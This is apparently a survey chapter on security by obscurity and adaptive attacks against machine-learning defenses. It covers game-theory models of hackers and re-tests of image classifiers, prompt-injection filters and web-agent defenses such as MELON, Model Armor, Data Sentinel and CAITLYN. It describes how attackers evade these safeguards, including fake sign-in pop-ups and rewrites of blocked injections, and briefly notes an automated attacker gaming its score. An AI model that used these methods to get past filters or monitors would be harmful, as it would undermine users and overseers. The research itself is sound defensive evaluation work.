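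where the maximum again runs over permitted alterations x′. Because it stands outside the average over θ, the attacker must choose x′ knowing the probabilities but not the draw. An attacker who also knew the draw could choose a different x′ for each θ, which would put the maximum inside that average. In the coin game this would raise the loss from 1/2 to 1.

Meunier and colleagues compared a defender who announces μ first with one who may choose μ after learning the attacker's strategy, which can itself be random. They proved that the lowest achievable loss is the same in both cases, though the defender who goes first may only be able to get arbitrarily close to it. Hiding the probabilities therefore gains the defender nothing against an attacker who plays perfectly, but it might help against one who is mistaken. For example, a company that secretly uses setting A 90 percent of the time will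 lose 10 percent of the time to an attacker who expects setting B, but 90 percent of the time to one who expects A.

Theory can prove that a good random mixture exists without providing one. Pinot and colleagues proved that, when the attacker incurs a small penalty for altering images, no deterministic classifier is the best choice against every attack, and that for any deterministic classifier some random mixture does better in the worst case. The mixtures they trained did not have this advantage. When Dbouk and Shanbhag varied the probabilities of choosing each classifier and measured the result with the stronger attack, using a single classifier was always best. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) later showed when such ensembles can help and proposed a way to train better ones.

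Randomness can even make a defense worse. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) studies attackers who submit the same input repeatedly. If a randomized classifier labels the input correctly with probability p, it does so N times in a row with probability pᴺ, which shrinks as N grows. If the designers fix the random choices in advance, the classifier gives the same answer every time, so repetition is useless. Fixed choices are better than random ones only against attackers who do not adapt. In the coin game, a fixed secret setting stops half of the attackers who keep repeating one attack, but none of those who try both attacks.

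Lucas and colleagues also fixed the random choices in three published defenses and attacked them with white-box access. Two were about as robust as before. The third adds random noise to a picture and then uses an image-generating model to clean it up. Its robust accuracy fell from 88 to 67 percent with one fixed noise pattern. It recovered to 83 percent with two alternating patterns and fully with three, so most of the protection evidently came from the cleaning.

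*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) gives a theoretical reason why fixed choices can work. Designers draw many random settings in advance, run all of them on each input, and take a majority vote. The number of settings they need grows only logarithmically with the number of alterations the attacker can make.

For example, suppose an attacker has a million ways to alter a picture, and each fools a randomized classifier 30 percent of the time. An attacker who tries ten times has a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If the designers instead draw 240 settings once and take a majority vote, a standard probability bound gives a better than 99 percent chance that none of the million alterations fools the majority. In that case, the designers could publish all 240 settings, because none of the attacker's alterations would work on that picture. The method doesn't help in the coin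 game, where each attack beats half the settings and the vote could go either way. For the 17³⁰⁷² alterations of a small photograph, the same bound requires more than 100,000 settings, so every classification would take a great deal of computation.

### Who examines a secret system

These games take the attacker's knowledge as given. In practice, people learn how a system works only if they expect it to be worth the effort, and a designer who keeps a system secret hopes that they will give up. Security experts have long argued, mostly from experience, that secrecy deters people who would report flaws more than people who would exploit them. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) uses game theory to study which group gives up first.

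Park and Park's simplest model has two hackers and two systems. The systems differ only in that anyone can examine the open one for free, while examining the closed one costs k, which can include the risk of a lawsuit as well as the work. Each hacker is bad with probability β and otherwise good. A good hacker who finds a flaw reports it so that the owner can fix it, while a bad one exploits or sells it. Finding the flaw first is worth V_B to a bad hacker and a smaller amount, V_G, to a good one, because criminals can earn far more from a serious flaw than researchers get in rewards and reputation.

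Each hacker chooses a system without seeing what the other does. A hacker who is alone with a system always finds its flaw. If both choose the same system, the more skilled one is likelier to find the flaw first. Let P_O and P_C be a hacker's chances of winning in the open and the closed system. The expected payoffs are V·P_O and V·P_C − k, where V is V_B or V_G, so the hacker chooses the closed system when

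P_C − P_O > k/V.

Because V_B is larger than V_G, a bad hacker is willing to examine the closed system for a smaller improvement in the odds than a good hacker would require. The closed system therefore attracts a higher proportion of bad hackers.

Park and Park prove that if V_B ≥ 2k, then in every equilibrium (a situation in which neither hacker could gain by changing plans alone), whoever finds the flaw in the closed system, if anyone does, is more likely to be bad than whoever finds the flaw in the open one. The condition ensures that at least some bad hackers examine the closed system. If everyone examined the open system, the least skilled bad hacker would have less than an even chance of success there and would expect less than V_B/2. That hacker would do better by switching to the closed system, because examining it without a competitor would bring V_B − k, which is at least V_B/2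 when V_B ≥ 2k.

Suppose V_B = 10, V_G = 4 and k = 2, which satisfies the condition. A bad hacker will choose the closed system if it improves the chance of winning by more than 20 percentage points, while a good hacker needs an improvement of more than 50. To get definite results, suppose also that half of all hackers are bad and that all are equally skilled, although skill varies in Park and Park's model. If everyone chose the open system, a bad hacker would expect a payoff of 5 there and could get 8 by switching. As more bad hackers switch, they compete more with each other, and the two systems become equally attractive to them when 60 percent of them have switched. All the good hackers stay with the open system.

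In this equilibrium, everyone who finds the flaw in the closed system is a bad hacker, compared with 29 percent of those who find the flaw in the open system. The closed system has the advantage that nobody examines it 49 percent of the time, but a bad hacker still finds its flaw first in 51 percent of cases, compared with 26 percent for the open system.

If k rises to 6, the condition fails, because V_B is less than 12. A good hacker would not pay 6 for something worth 4. A bad hacker could get 10 − 6 = 4 from the closed system, but expects 5 from sharing the open one with an equally skilled rival. So nobody examines the closed system, and secrecy protects it completely, while a bad hacker finds the open system's flaw half the time. But if skills differ enough that a bad hacker has less than a 40 percent chance of winning in the open system, that hacker would do better to pay the 6. When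 the condition fails, hackers may therefore all leave the closed system alone, but it is not certain that they will.

### When there are many hackers

A popular system has more than two people looking for flaws in it. In Park and Park's larger model, the number of hackers is random, with average λ, and their motivation varies. Bad hackers tend to be more motivated to find a flaw, though some good hackers are more motivated than some bad ones. The two systems can also differ in value.

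For any λ, if someone finds a flaw in each system, the finder is more likely to be a good hacker in the open system than in the closed one. If λ is large enough, a good hacker is also more likely to find the flaw first in the open system, even after accounting for the chance that nobody finds it. For such λ, a bad hacker is more likely to find it first in the closed system, provided that bad hackers are sufficiently overrepresented among the most motivated people. Park and Park extend these results to any number of open and closed systems.

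With many hackers, secrecy no longer keeps everyone out. The open system becomes so crowded that each hacker has little chance of finding anything first, and the most motivated start paying to examine the closed one. The model places no upper limit on motivation, so with enough hackers, someone will pay the price however high it is. Park and Park show that the result still holds with a limit, if the limit is high enough. A company whose secrets would cost more to uncover than they are worth to anyone can reasonably object that the theorem does not apply to it.

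Park and Park estimated how many hackers are "large enough" if 20 percent are bad and the systems are equally valuable. When bad hackers were on average twice as motivated as good ones, between 6 and 28 hackers were enough, depending on the cost of examining the closed system and how much skill mattered. The number rose to 4,303 when the two groups were almost equally motivated, skill mattered a great deal, and the cost was high. These estimates are deliberately cautious, so the true numbers are probably lower.

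The theorem also requires at least a few good hackers who can examine the open system without effort. If everyone has to spend even a little effort, the result may fail for very large numbers of hackers, though Park and Park expect it to hold for realistic numbers. This condition matters in practice because published code can take weeks to understand. However, they note that people sometimes discover flaws by accident, which takes no effort.

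### From software flaws to trained models

In Park and Park's model, security benefits when a good hacker finds a flaw first, because the owner can then fix it. The model does not cover what happens after the discovery. A programmer can often repair ordinary software by correcting a few lines, but a developer who learns of a jailbreak may have to retrain the machine-learning model, which may still be vulnerable to a slightly different jailbreak or get worse at something else.

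The difference could reverse the result. In the example with k = 2, a good hacker found the open system's flaw first in 65 percent of cases. Suppose the owner fixes only half of the reported flaws and attackers eventually find the rest. Attackers then find the open system's flaw in 58.5 percent of cases, compared with 51 percent for the closed system. The open system would be safer only if the owner fixed more than about 62 percent of the reported flaws.

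Park and Park do discuss AI, which has made it much easier to find flaws in software, while people still have to check the reports and install the repairs. The backlog of unrepaired flaws is growing. They argue that this may discourage good hackers, who want their discoveries fixed, which would strengthen the model's conclusion. It would strengthen the conclusion about who finds flaws first. But if owners repair fewer flaws, a good hacker's discoveries also matter less, so the case for openness could weaken overall.

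Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) asked in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* what AI developers could learn from computer security's long experience with openness. They generally favor openness, but found several ways in which AI differs. One is that security engineers can usually separate a system's design from the private data it handles, so a cipher's designer can publish everything but the key without revealing anyone's letters. A trained model's behavior, however, depends on its training data, and publishing the model can expose some of that data. For example, a hospital that publishes a diagnostic model may reveal something about its patients.

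Another difference is that once people know which measure developers use to train a model or to decide what a filter should block, they can aim for a good score without doing what the measure was meant to encourage. Hall and colleagues knew of no good parallel in security research for a system that becomes less useful simply because its workings are public. A filter that people can exploit this way is insecure by Kerckhoffs's standard, but knowing that does not help a developer who has no better measure.

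Hall and colleagues also mention a suggestion that AI may have more in common with biosecurity, the effort to prevent the spread of dangerous organisms, because vulnerabilities are hard to fix in both fields. A software company can often fix a flaw by sending customers an update, but there is no similarly quick way to fix a weakness in the human immune system. There is more reason to be careful about whom to tell about a flaw when it is hard to fix.

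Park and Park's theorem is about whether to publish a system. It doesn't establish that companies should test their filters against fully informed attackers, because a company can run that test without publishing the filter. It does give companies a reason to doubt that a secret filter will face only ignorant attackers, since the people who bother to study it may be those with the most to gain from breaking it. The model leaves out attackers who never study the system, such as a chatbot user who copies a jailbreak from an Internet forum. There may be many such attackers, and secrecy may work quite well against them.

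Both papers, which Sunoo Park co-wrote, accept that secrecy can make attacks harder. Hall and colleagues call the idea "in a technical sense correct" because attackers have to do extra work if designers use the best protection available and also hide how the system works. They object to relying on secrecy as the main protection.

How much the extra work protects a system depends partly on how many attackers have to do it. In Park and Park's model, everyone who examines the closed system has to do the extra work, k. In reality, one person can do it and publish the results, leaving almost no extra work for everyone else. A company benefits more from secrecy if it changes its filter often enough that attackers have to keep repeating the work.

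## Experiments that re-tested published defenses

The people who invent a defense usually run the first test of it, and they hope it will pass. Since 2017, other researchers have re-tested defenses that had good published scores, using attacks designed for each one. Most scores fell sharply, many to zero. These re-tests are the best-known experimental evidence for perfect-knowledge evaluation, although they often gave the attacker more time and computing power as well as more knowledge.

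### Ten detectors

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors of altered images from the first seven papers to propose such detectors, which left them little room to pick easy targets. The first attacker they tried did not know that a detector was present but used a stronger attack than some of the papers had. Against this attacker, six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had reported. When the attacker knew everything about the detector, five of the ten gave no protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images such as handwritten digits.

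One of the detectors was a second neural network that read the classifier's inner layers. It caught 99 percent of the images produced by simple attacks. Carlini and Wagner also tested this kind of detector against the stronger attack, which was not designed to evade it. The best version they could train caught 81 percent of the attack images but also flagged 28 percent of ordinary ones. An attack designed to evade the detector fooled both it and the classifier. The alterations were 34 percent larger than those needed to fool an unprotected classifier, but they were still invisible.

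Tests of another detector show the effect of an attacker's knowledge more clearly, because all the attackers used the same program. The detector was a classifier retrained to put altered images in a category of their own. On handwritten digits, it caught 98.5 percent of the images from an attacker who was unaware of this training. An attacker who ran the program directly on the retrained classifier succeeded every time, with alterations only 10 percent larger than an unprotected classifier required. The limited-knowledge attacker, who knew about the defense but did not have its parameters, attacked a similar classifier trained on other data. The resulting images fooled the real classifier 98 percent of the time, but the alterations were more than twice as large and therefore easier to see.

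Some detectors relied on a quirk of the data. One used a statistical difference between ordinary and altered digits, which Carlini and Wagner traced to the edges of the images. Images in the standard digit dataset have blank margins, and typical attacks leave faint marks there. An attacker who knows this can avoid changing the margins. The detector was useless on color photographs, which have no such margins.

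### Masked gradients

Many attacks use a model's gradient to work out how to change an input so that it fools the model. Researchers call it *gradient masking* when a defense distorts this gradient. For example, a defense can make the gradient zero almost everywhere, which leaves these attacks with no direction to follow even though the inputs that fool the model still exist.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined all nine defenses accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of them masked the gradient. Some used operations, such as rounding, that have no useful gradient. Others added randomness, so that each measurement of the gradient gave a different direction, or ran the image through so many steps of computation that the gradient shrank to nothing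 or became enormous. The re-test defeated six of the seven completely and one partly, while staying within each paper's own limits on how far the attacker could alter an image.

Thermometer encoding converts the brightness of a pixel into discrete steps, written as a row of ones and zeros. A brightness of 0.66, for example, becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A slight change in brightness usually has no effect and occasionally flips a digit. The designers combined this encoding with *adversarial training*, in which a classifier trains on altered images until it labels them correctly, and reported 80 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. In their own tests, a transfer attack lowered accuracy to 67 percent and did better than their white-box attack, which suggested that the white-box attack was weak. Athalye and colleagues later lowered accuracy to 30 percent.

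Another defense randomly resized and padded each image. Its designers had considered a stronger attack than the ones they ran but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack, and accuracy fell from 32.8 percent to zero.

All nine papers had claimed that their defenses could withstand an attacker with white-box access. The attackers in the original tests therefore nominally knew as much as those in the re-test, which differed mainly in using better attacks.

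### Designers who had tried to break their own work

Designers responded to these results by running adaptive attacks more often. According to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, almost none ran them in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. To find out whether the new scores were more trustworthy, Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defenses from three leading conferences, keeping only one when two rested on the same idea. They published results for all thirteen defenses they had selected at the start. The designers of ten had run their own adaptive attacks.

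Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen defenses with white-box access, which the designers had assumed an attacker would have, and substantially weakened all of them. The table gives some of the scores from the two re-tests. The scores can't be used to rank the defenses because the image datasets and permitted alterations differ between rows.

| Defense | Re-test | Published robust accuracy | After the re-test |
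|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Athalye and colleagues | 80% | 30% |
| Cleaning the image with a generative model | Athalye and colleagues | 46% | 9% |
| Network that keeps only its strongest signals, with adversarial training | Tramèr and colleagues | 50% | 0.16% |
| Ensemble trained for diversity | Tramèr and colleagues | 48% | 0% |
| Ensemble with error-correcting codes | Tramèr and colleagues | 57% | under 5% |
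| Blending the image with others | Tramèr and colleagues | about 57% | 44% |
| Deleting and restoring random pixels, with adversarial training | Tramèr and colleagues | about 50% | 32% |
| Set of adversarially trained detectors | Tramèr and colleagues | 55% | 37% |

Tramèr and colleagues broke the ensemble trained for diversity without any special insight into the defense, by running standard attacks for long enough. Its designers had run several such attacks for only ten steps each. Tripling the step size of one of them lowered the ensemble's accuracy from 48 to 26 percent. Running it for 50 steps lowered accuracy to 20 percent, and 250 steps lowered it to 10 percent. Repeating the attack three times on each picture left 7 percent, and adding a different published attack eliminated what remained.

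Other designers had written attacks that were too complicated, or had reused an attack that beat an earlier defense without adapting it to their own. One defense blended each image with others. Its designers found that their adaptive attack did about as well as one that ignored the defense, and they could have taken this as a sign that the attack was flawed. In the re-test, the defended classifier scored 43.9 percent, barely more than the 42.5 percent it scored without blending.

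Tramèr and colleagues sent their results to the defenses' designers before publishing them. One group did not reply, and all the others acknowledged that the attacks worked.

No single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defenses, and in 2020 Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. Language models now do much of the work of devising these attacks.

### Twelve defenses for language models

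When researchers began defending language models, many went back to weaker tests. They typically tested a new defense against a fixed list of known jailbreaks or prompt injections, or against a standard attack program with a small budget. Nasr and colleagues chose twelve defenses that covered a wide range of techniques and attacked each with the method they thought most likely to succeed.

Three of the defenses change the instructions that the model receives. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds an instruction automatically optimized against known jailbreaks. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters that look for suspicious text. Data Sentinel and MELON depend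 on the attacker not knowing part of the test they apply.

Nasr and colleagues used four families of attack, all of which repeat the same cycle of proposing an attack, scoring it, keeping the best attempts and revising them:

- The gradient-based attack uses the model's internal calculations to choose which words to change. They considered such attacks unreliable for language models and tried this one only on RPO.
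- In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model proposes an attack, sees the response and a score, and tries again, for five rounds in each of 32 sessions per case. Training then adjusts the attacking model's parameters to favor what worked. The model also received the section of the defense's paper that explained the method.
- In the search attack, one language model rewrites the most promising earlier attempts while another rates the results from 1 to 10. It could query the defended system up to 800 times in each scenario.
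- For the human attack, they held an online competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defenses. Reinforcement learning succeeded 98 percent of the time against RPO, and the gradient-based attack succeeded 96 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning succeeded every time against both StruQ and Circuit Breakers. The search attack raised the success rate against MetaSecAlign from the originally reported 2 percent to 96 percent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks for AI agents. PIGuard did best among the filters, but the search attack beat it 71 percent of the time with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model.

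An automated attacker can also learn to earn a high score without achieving the attack's goal. Against StruQ, for example, the attacking model earned a high score by repeating a phrase many times, only because language models tend to echo repetition. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all the successful attacks by hand.

They also tested the models without any of these defenses as a baseline. The next table gives attack success rates on AgentDojo for two models that were current in 2025, first for a single fixed prompt injection and then for the search attack.

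| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |

GPT-5 Mini scored perfectly against the fixed injection with no defense, so its perfect score with each of these defenses is not evidence that the defense works. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, four of the five defenses let through a substantial share of even the fixed injections.

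### What the human attackers did

The competitors wrote their prompt injections in a text box and could watch the agent respond. The organizers hid the names of the models and did not tell the competitors that defenses might be in place. Of the 29 scenarios that both the competitors and the search program attacked, the competitors succeeded in all of them and the program in 69 percent.

These two figures describe very different efforts. A scenario counted as a human success if any competitor managed it, and up to several hundred people tried each one. The program made one run per scenario, and Nasr and colleagues thought that several independent runs would have helped it considerably. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in about 75 percent, roughly two scenarios more than the program, and the other two did worse than it. The result is good evidence that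 a large, motivated crowd will get past a defense, but much weaker evidence that a skilled person beats a machine. Attacking programs have also had better models to work with since then.

Most individual submissions failed. In the challenge with Spotlighting, fewer than 1 percent of submissions succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, compared with 44 percent against Gemini 2.5 Flash. The success rate per submission was higher with Spotlighting than without it for four of the six model settings in that challenge, while for Grok 4 it fell from 10.9 to 2.7 percent. Competitors may have learned from one challenge to the next, so the increases don't prove that the defense made the agents more vulnerable. These rates are relevant to a company that can ban an account after a few failed attempts, but the 29 out of 29 result is more relevant if attackers can keep trying.

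### Web agents and harmless-looking pop-ups

A web agent clicks and types on websites for its user, and many agents work from screenshots. In *visual prompt injection*, an attacker places misleading content where the agent will see it. Earlier tests mostly used pop-ups that openly stated what the attacker wanted. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used pop-ups that looked like ordinary notices, such as a request to sign in again. Clicking the button opened a page controlled by the attacker or started a harmful download, but the screenshot did not show the link's address.

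They tested ten defense configurations on an agent that saw only screenshots and eleven on an agent that also received a list of the page's buttons and links. Their adaptive attacker knew how each defense worked, including its inputs and decision rules, but not its parameters. A language model revised the wording and appearance of each pop-up based on how the defense reacted, with at most ten attempts per page. The attack counted as successful if the agent typed into the fake sign-in page, granted a permission or requested the harmful file before the defense intervened.

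The adapted pop-ups succeeded about 92 percent of the time on average against both agents. That figure overstates the effect of adapting them, because the original pop-ups already succeeded 92 percent of the time against the first agent and 89 percent against the second without a defense, and most of the defenses barely lowered those rates. Several of these defenses had stopped nearly all the older, more explicit pop-ups, so an attacker could defeat them by changing the kind of pop-up, even without knowing how they worked.

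Only three defenses gave much protection to begin with. SnapGuard looks for statistical signs of an injection in the screenshot. DeAction uses a second model to check whether each action fits the user's request, and In-Context Defense shows the agent examples of how to resist an attack.

| Defense | Screenshots only, original pop-ups | Screenshots only, adapted | Screenshots and page elements, original pop-ups | Screenshots and page elements, adapted |
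|---|---|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard | 24.3% | 78.3% | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| DeAction | 60.9% | 88.3% | 70.4% | 74.1% |
| In-Context Defense | 36.9% | 69.8% | 90.9% | 95.2% |

SnapGuard's apparent success was largely accidental. Nearly all its alarms came from a check of image complexity, which was triggered by the plain borders in many of the screenshots. The protection did not last because the attacker was allowed to change the page's background.

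Zhang and colleagues used a fairly small open-weight model both as the agent and as a replacement for DeAction's original second model, so a stronger model might do better. However, pop-ups that succeeded against this agent also worked, unchanged, 84 to 95 percent of the time on two other models. After they trained an existing detector on their own attack pages, it stopped all the original pop-ups but also raised alarms on 39 to 77 percent of legitimate ones.

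### Defenses that held

Some defenses survived perfect-knowledge re-testing, so it can help people choose between defenses, contrary to the objection that every defense fails it. At ICLR 2018, Athalye and colleagues could not disprove the claims made for ordinary adversarial training, which kept 47 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, or for a variant of it, whose designers had run a strong attack themselves and reported only 16 percent.

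Adversarial training chooses the classifier's parameters θ to make the worst-case loss as small as possible:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max L(f_θ(x′), y) ].

In practice, a program attacks the current classifier, adjusts θ to correct the mistakes it finds, and then attacks the new version, so the classifier faces an adaptive attacker throughout training. The protection applies mainly to the kind of alteration used in training, and the method was hard to use on large images at the time. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues reviewed the evidence and still identified this approach, which generates new attacks during training, as the only form of adversarial training shown to give meaningful robustness. StruQ, Circuit Breakers and MetaSecAlign instead train on attacks prepared in advance.

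The 2018 re-test also left out two defenses that came with mathematical proofs, which no attack within the proven limits can overturn.

The re-tests also show that weak tests can rank defenses in the wrong order. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training did better than adversarial training alone in its designers' tests, at 80 percent compared with about 50. Under the stronger attack it did worse, at 30 percent compared with 47, because its designers had trained it against a weak attack and it had not learned to resist a strong one. The ranking of defenses for web agents also changed. SnapGuard was the best defense for both agents against the original pop-ups, but against adapted pop-ups In-Context Defense did better on one agent and DeAction did better on the other.

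An attack that beats nearly every defense can still need more queries against some than others. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search attack needed a median of 13 queries to first succeed with no defense, 14 with Spotlighting, 30 with Protect AI and 46 with PIGuard. These medians leave out the scenarios where the search never succeeded, so they understate PIGuard's advantage. However, the agent completed only 39 percent of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard, compared with 74 percent without it, and a filter that blocks a lot of legitimate work will block some attacks too.

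Nasr and colleagues deliberately skipped a promising group of designs that includes CaMeL. In these designs, the agent decides which steps to take before it reads any untrusted material, so an instruction hidden in an email cannot add a step to the plan. The researchers' attack would have been certain to fail against these designs in most of the chosen scenarios. They noted that such designs suit only some tasks, because an agent often has to read something before it knows what to do next.

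Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), who developed a competing defense, later compared CaMeL with a dozen other defenses in *RATION*, using four sets of tasks. On AgentDojo, CaMeL reduced the attack success rate from 62.5 to 0.2 percent, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 86 to 42.5 percent. On tasks that required the agent to change its plans as it went along, CaMeL again stopped almost every attack, but the agent completed none of the tasks. On DTap, a newer and more varied collection whose attacks an AI agent had devised, 28.4 percent of attacks succeeded despite CaMeL, compared with 38.7 percent with no defense. This may be partly because an attacker can still make a fixed plan go wrong by supplying false information for one of its steps. None of the attacks in these tests was designed for CaMeL, so a tailored one could do better.

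RATION limits the total risk an agent may take during a task, for example by counting how often it changes files or contacts other people. Its developers, Du and colleagues, used their knowledge of its design to attack it on DTap's telecommunications tasks. Automated attacks tuned to RATION succeeded 12 to 15.7 percent of the time, compared with 6.4 percent for DTap's own attacks. Most of the successful ones altered the descriptions of the agent's tools, which are trusted under RATION's threat model. After the developers added a check that restored the original descriptions, the rate fell to 1.2 percent. That is much lower than the rate for most defenses against informed attackers, but the developers ran the test themselves, and many of the results that Tramèr and colleagues overturned had also come from designers' own adaptive tests.

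### Whose knowledge, and how much effort

The researchers who ran these re-tests chose the targets themselves. The ten detectors and the nine ICLR defenses were selected by simple rules, so they represent the work of their time fairly well. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose for variety, as did Nasr and colleagues, who also left out the designs their attack was least likely to beat. The results of these two studies therefore cannot be used to estimate what share of all defenses would fail. Nicholas Carlini co-wrote all four studies, though Zhang and colleagues, working separately, found much the same thing.

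None of this casts much doubt on the individual failures. An image that fools a classifier does so no matter who made it, and both re-tests of image defenses after the 2017 one came with published code that others could run.

It is harder to say why the defenses failed, because a typical re-test replaced a quick, generic attack with a long one that experts had designed for the target, which increased knowledge, skill and computing power all at once. The diversity-trained ensemble's score fell to zero under attacks that differed mainly in running longer. In contrast, the classifier with a special category for altered images went from catching 98.5 percent of them to catching none when the same attack program was adjusted to account for the defense.

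For language models, much of the increase did not come from knowing the defense. The search attack's success rate went from 0 to 75 percent on GPT-5 Mini with no added defense. The competitors who broke all 29 scenarios had not been told about the defenses either, though they could learn from the agents' responses. Nasr and colleagues nevertheless recommended that companies give human testers the details of any defense, which would be a harder test than the one they ran.

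Access to the parameters also mattered less than the term "perfect knowledge" might suggest, since the search attack and the adapted pop-ups both worked by querying the defended system. These results strongly support attacking a defense persistently and adjusting to its responses, but they give weaker support for assuming that the attacker has the parameters. To measure the value of knowledge alone, an experiment would have to give two attackers the same method and budget and tell only one of them how the defense works.

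## Experiments that varied what the attacker knows

Nasr and colleagues came close to running such an experiment on MELON, one of the twelve defenses they attacked. MELON protects an AI agent from prompt injection by running it twice. In the ordinary run, it records every action the agent takes with its tools, such as sending an email. It then runs the agent again, but asks it only to summarize whatever the tools returned the first time. Writing a summary doesn't require sending an email, so if the agent tries to send the same one again, the instruction probably came from the material it was reading, and MELON raises an alarm.

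MELON works best if the attacker does not know about the second run. The researchers used their search attack against an agent based on Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from 2024. When the attacking model had no information about MELON, the attack succeeded 76 percent of the time. When the model had full knowledge of MELON's paper and code, it quickly found injections that the agent followed in the ordinary run and ignored in the second, and the attack succeeded 95 percent of the time.

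The same attack succeeded every time when the agent had no defense, so MELON stopped 24 percent of the uninformed attacks and 5 percent of the informed ones. About four-fifths of its protection therefore depended on the attacker's ignorance. The uninformed attacker still usually succeeded, because some of its many variants happened to trigger the harmful action only in the ordinary run.

The size of the gap is uncertain. The researchers' AgentDojo test set had 80 cases, so 19 percentage points is about 15 cases. The program searched only once per case, and its results varied a lot between searches.

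MELON did better against the people in the researchers' competition, who did not know that the agents might have defenses. They attacked the same task with and without MELON on six model settings, and a smaller share of their submissions succeeded with MELON on five of them. For Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, the share fell from 11.1 to 0.4 percent. The competitors still produced 69 successful injections against MELON, so a secret check can stop most attempts and still let some through when many people attack it.

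### Learning from a closed system's answers

Nasr and colleagues attacked Model Armor, Google's commercial filter, without knowing its design, which Google keeps private. After each attempt, their search program received the agent's response, the filter's confidence score, and whether the filter had raised an alarm. The attack succeeded in 90 percent of cases on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the median successful search took 22 queries, compared with 13 without the filter.

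The filter helped more on other models. The attack's success rate fell from 100 to 82 percent on Llama-3.3-70B and from 75 to 56 percent on GPT-5 Mini. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Model Armor did exactly as well as Protect AI, a filter that anyone can download, and worse than PIGuard. These results show that a private design offers little protection when the attacker can make many attempts and gets a detailed answer to each. Google could make the attack harder by hiding the scores, but the experiment did not measure how much harder. The results also don't show what Google would lose by publishing its design, because the search program did not use the parameters of the downloadable filters either.

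A test of Data Sentinel shows that a description of the defense may be of little use without such answers. Data Sentinel gives a second model a secret word to repeat and tells it to ignore the text under inspection. If the model fails to repeat the word, Data Sentinel flags the text as containing instructions. The attacking model in this test had the methods section of Data Sentinel's paper from the start, yet nearly all its early attempts failed. As training continued, it found a few that partly worked and refined them into an attack that got past the defense in every case.

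### An attacker who can read the rules

A company can also respond to exposure by changing the defense. *CAITLYN* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a scanner that inspects outside material before an agent reads it. When an attack gets through, a language model writes new detection rules, and the system tests them on known attacks and harmless text before using them. Four rules written this way reduced the success rate of 200 new attacks against an agent called OpenClaw from 77 to 38.5 percent.

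The researchers then gave the code of the four rules to another language model, which acted as the attacker, and asked it to rewrite 113 attacks that the scanner had blocked. The attacker could submit up to five versions of each attack and learned only whether the scanner blocked them. It also had to keep the original target, such as the address the agent should send something to.

| Outcome | Attacks |
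|---|---|
| Could not evade, because a rule matched the required target | 50 |
| Evaded the scanner within five attempts | 38 |
| Failed in all five attempts | 25 |
| Total | 113 |

The attacker therefore evaded the scanner in 34 percent of all the blocked cases, or 60 percent of the 63 that it could usefully rewrite. The 34 percent figure may understate the risk, since a real attacker might use a different address. On the other hand, Liang and colleagues counted every attack that got past the scanner as successful, and the agent might still have ignored some of these. They did not test an attacker who had five attempts but could not see the rules, so the experiment does not show how many of the 38 evasions depended on seeing the rules.

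The system then used the 38 successful rewrites to write one more rule, which caught all of them. The share of harmless texts that set off an alarm rose from 0.4 to 2 percent. For an agent that reads 1,000 harmless texts a day, that means 20 false alarms instead of 4. In a separate test, however, the rate stayed at 1.6 percent while the system added four rules over nine waves of new attacks.

One update restored the scanner's coverage of attacks it had already seen. The attacker did not get to read the new rule and try again, so nobody knows how long the repair would have lasted. The system may also fail to find a new rule when it needs one. When it was developing the original four, 59 of its 77 attempts ended without an acceptable rule.

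### Stand-ins and partial knowledge

Earlier experiments on simpler classifiers compared attackers with different amounts of knowledge. In their 2014 work on support vector machines, a type of classifier then common in security, Biggio and colleagues tried to get malicious PDF files past a detector that counted keywords in each file's internal structure. Their attacker could add keywords but not remove them, because removing them might break the file.

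An attacker with perfect knowledge almost always got past the simplest version of the detector by adding 5 to 10 keywords. A second attacker knew the learning algorithm and which keywords the detector counted, but not its learned parameters. This attacker trained a substitute detector on 100 files, a fifth as many as the real detector was trained on, and designed the attack against the substitute. This attack succeeded only slightly less often.

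The stand-in detector worked about as well when the attacker labeled the 100 files correctly without consulting the real detector, because the real detector labeled almost all such files correctly. In this case, keeping the parameters secret and refusing to answer queries were both nearly useless. The result depended on the attacker having similar files and knowing what the detector measured. It may not apply to large language models, which are far harder to imitate with 100 examples.

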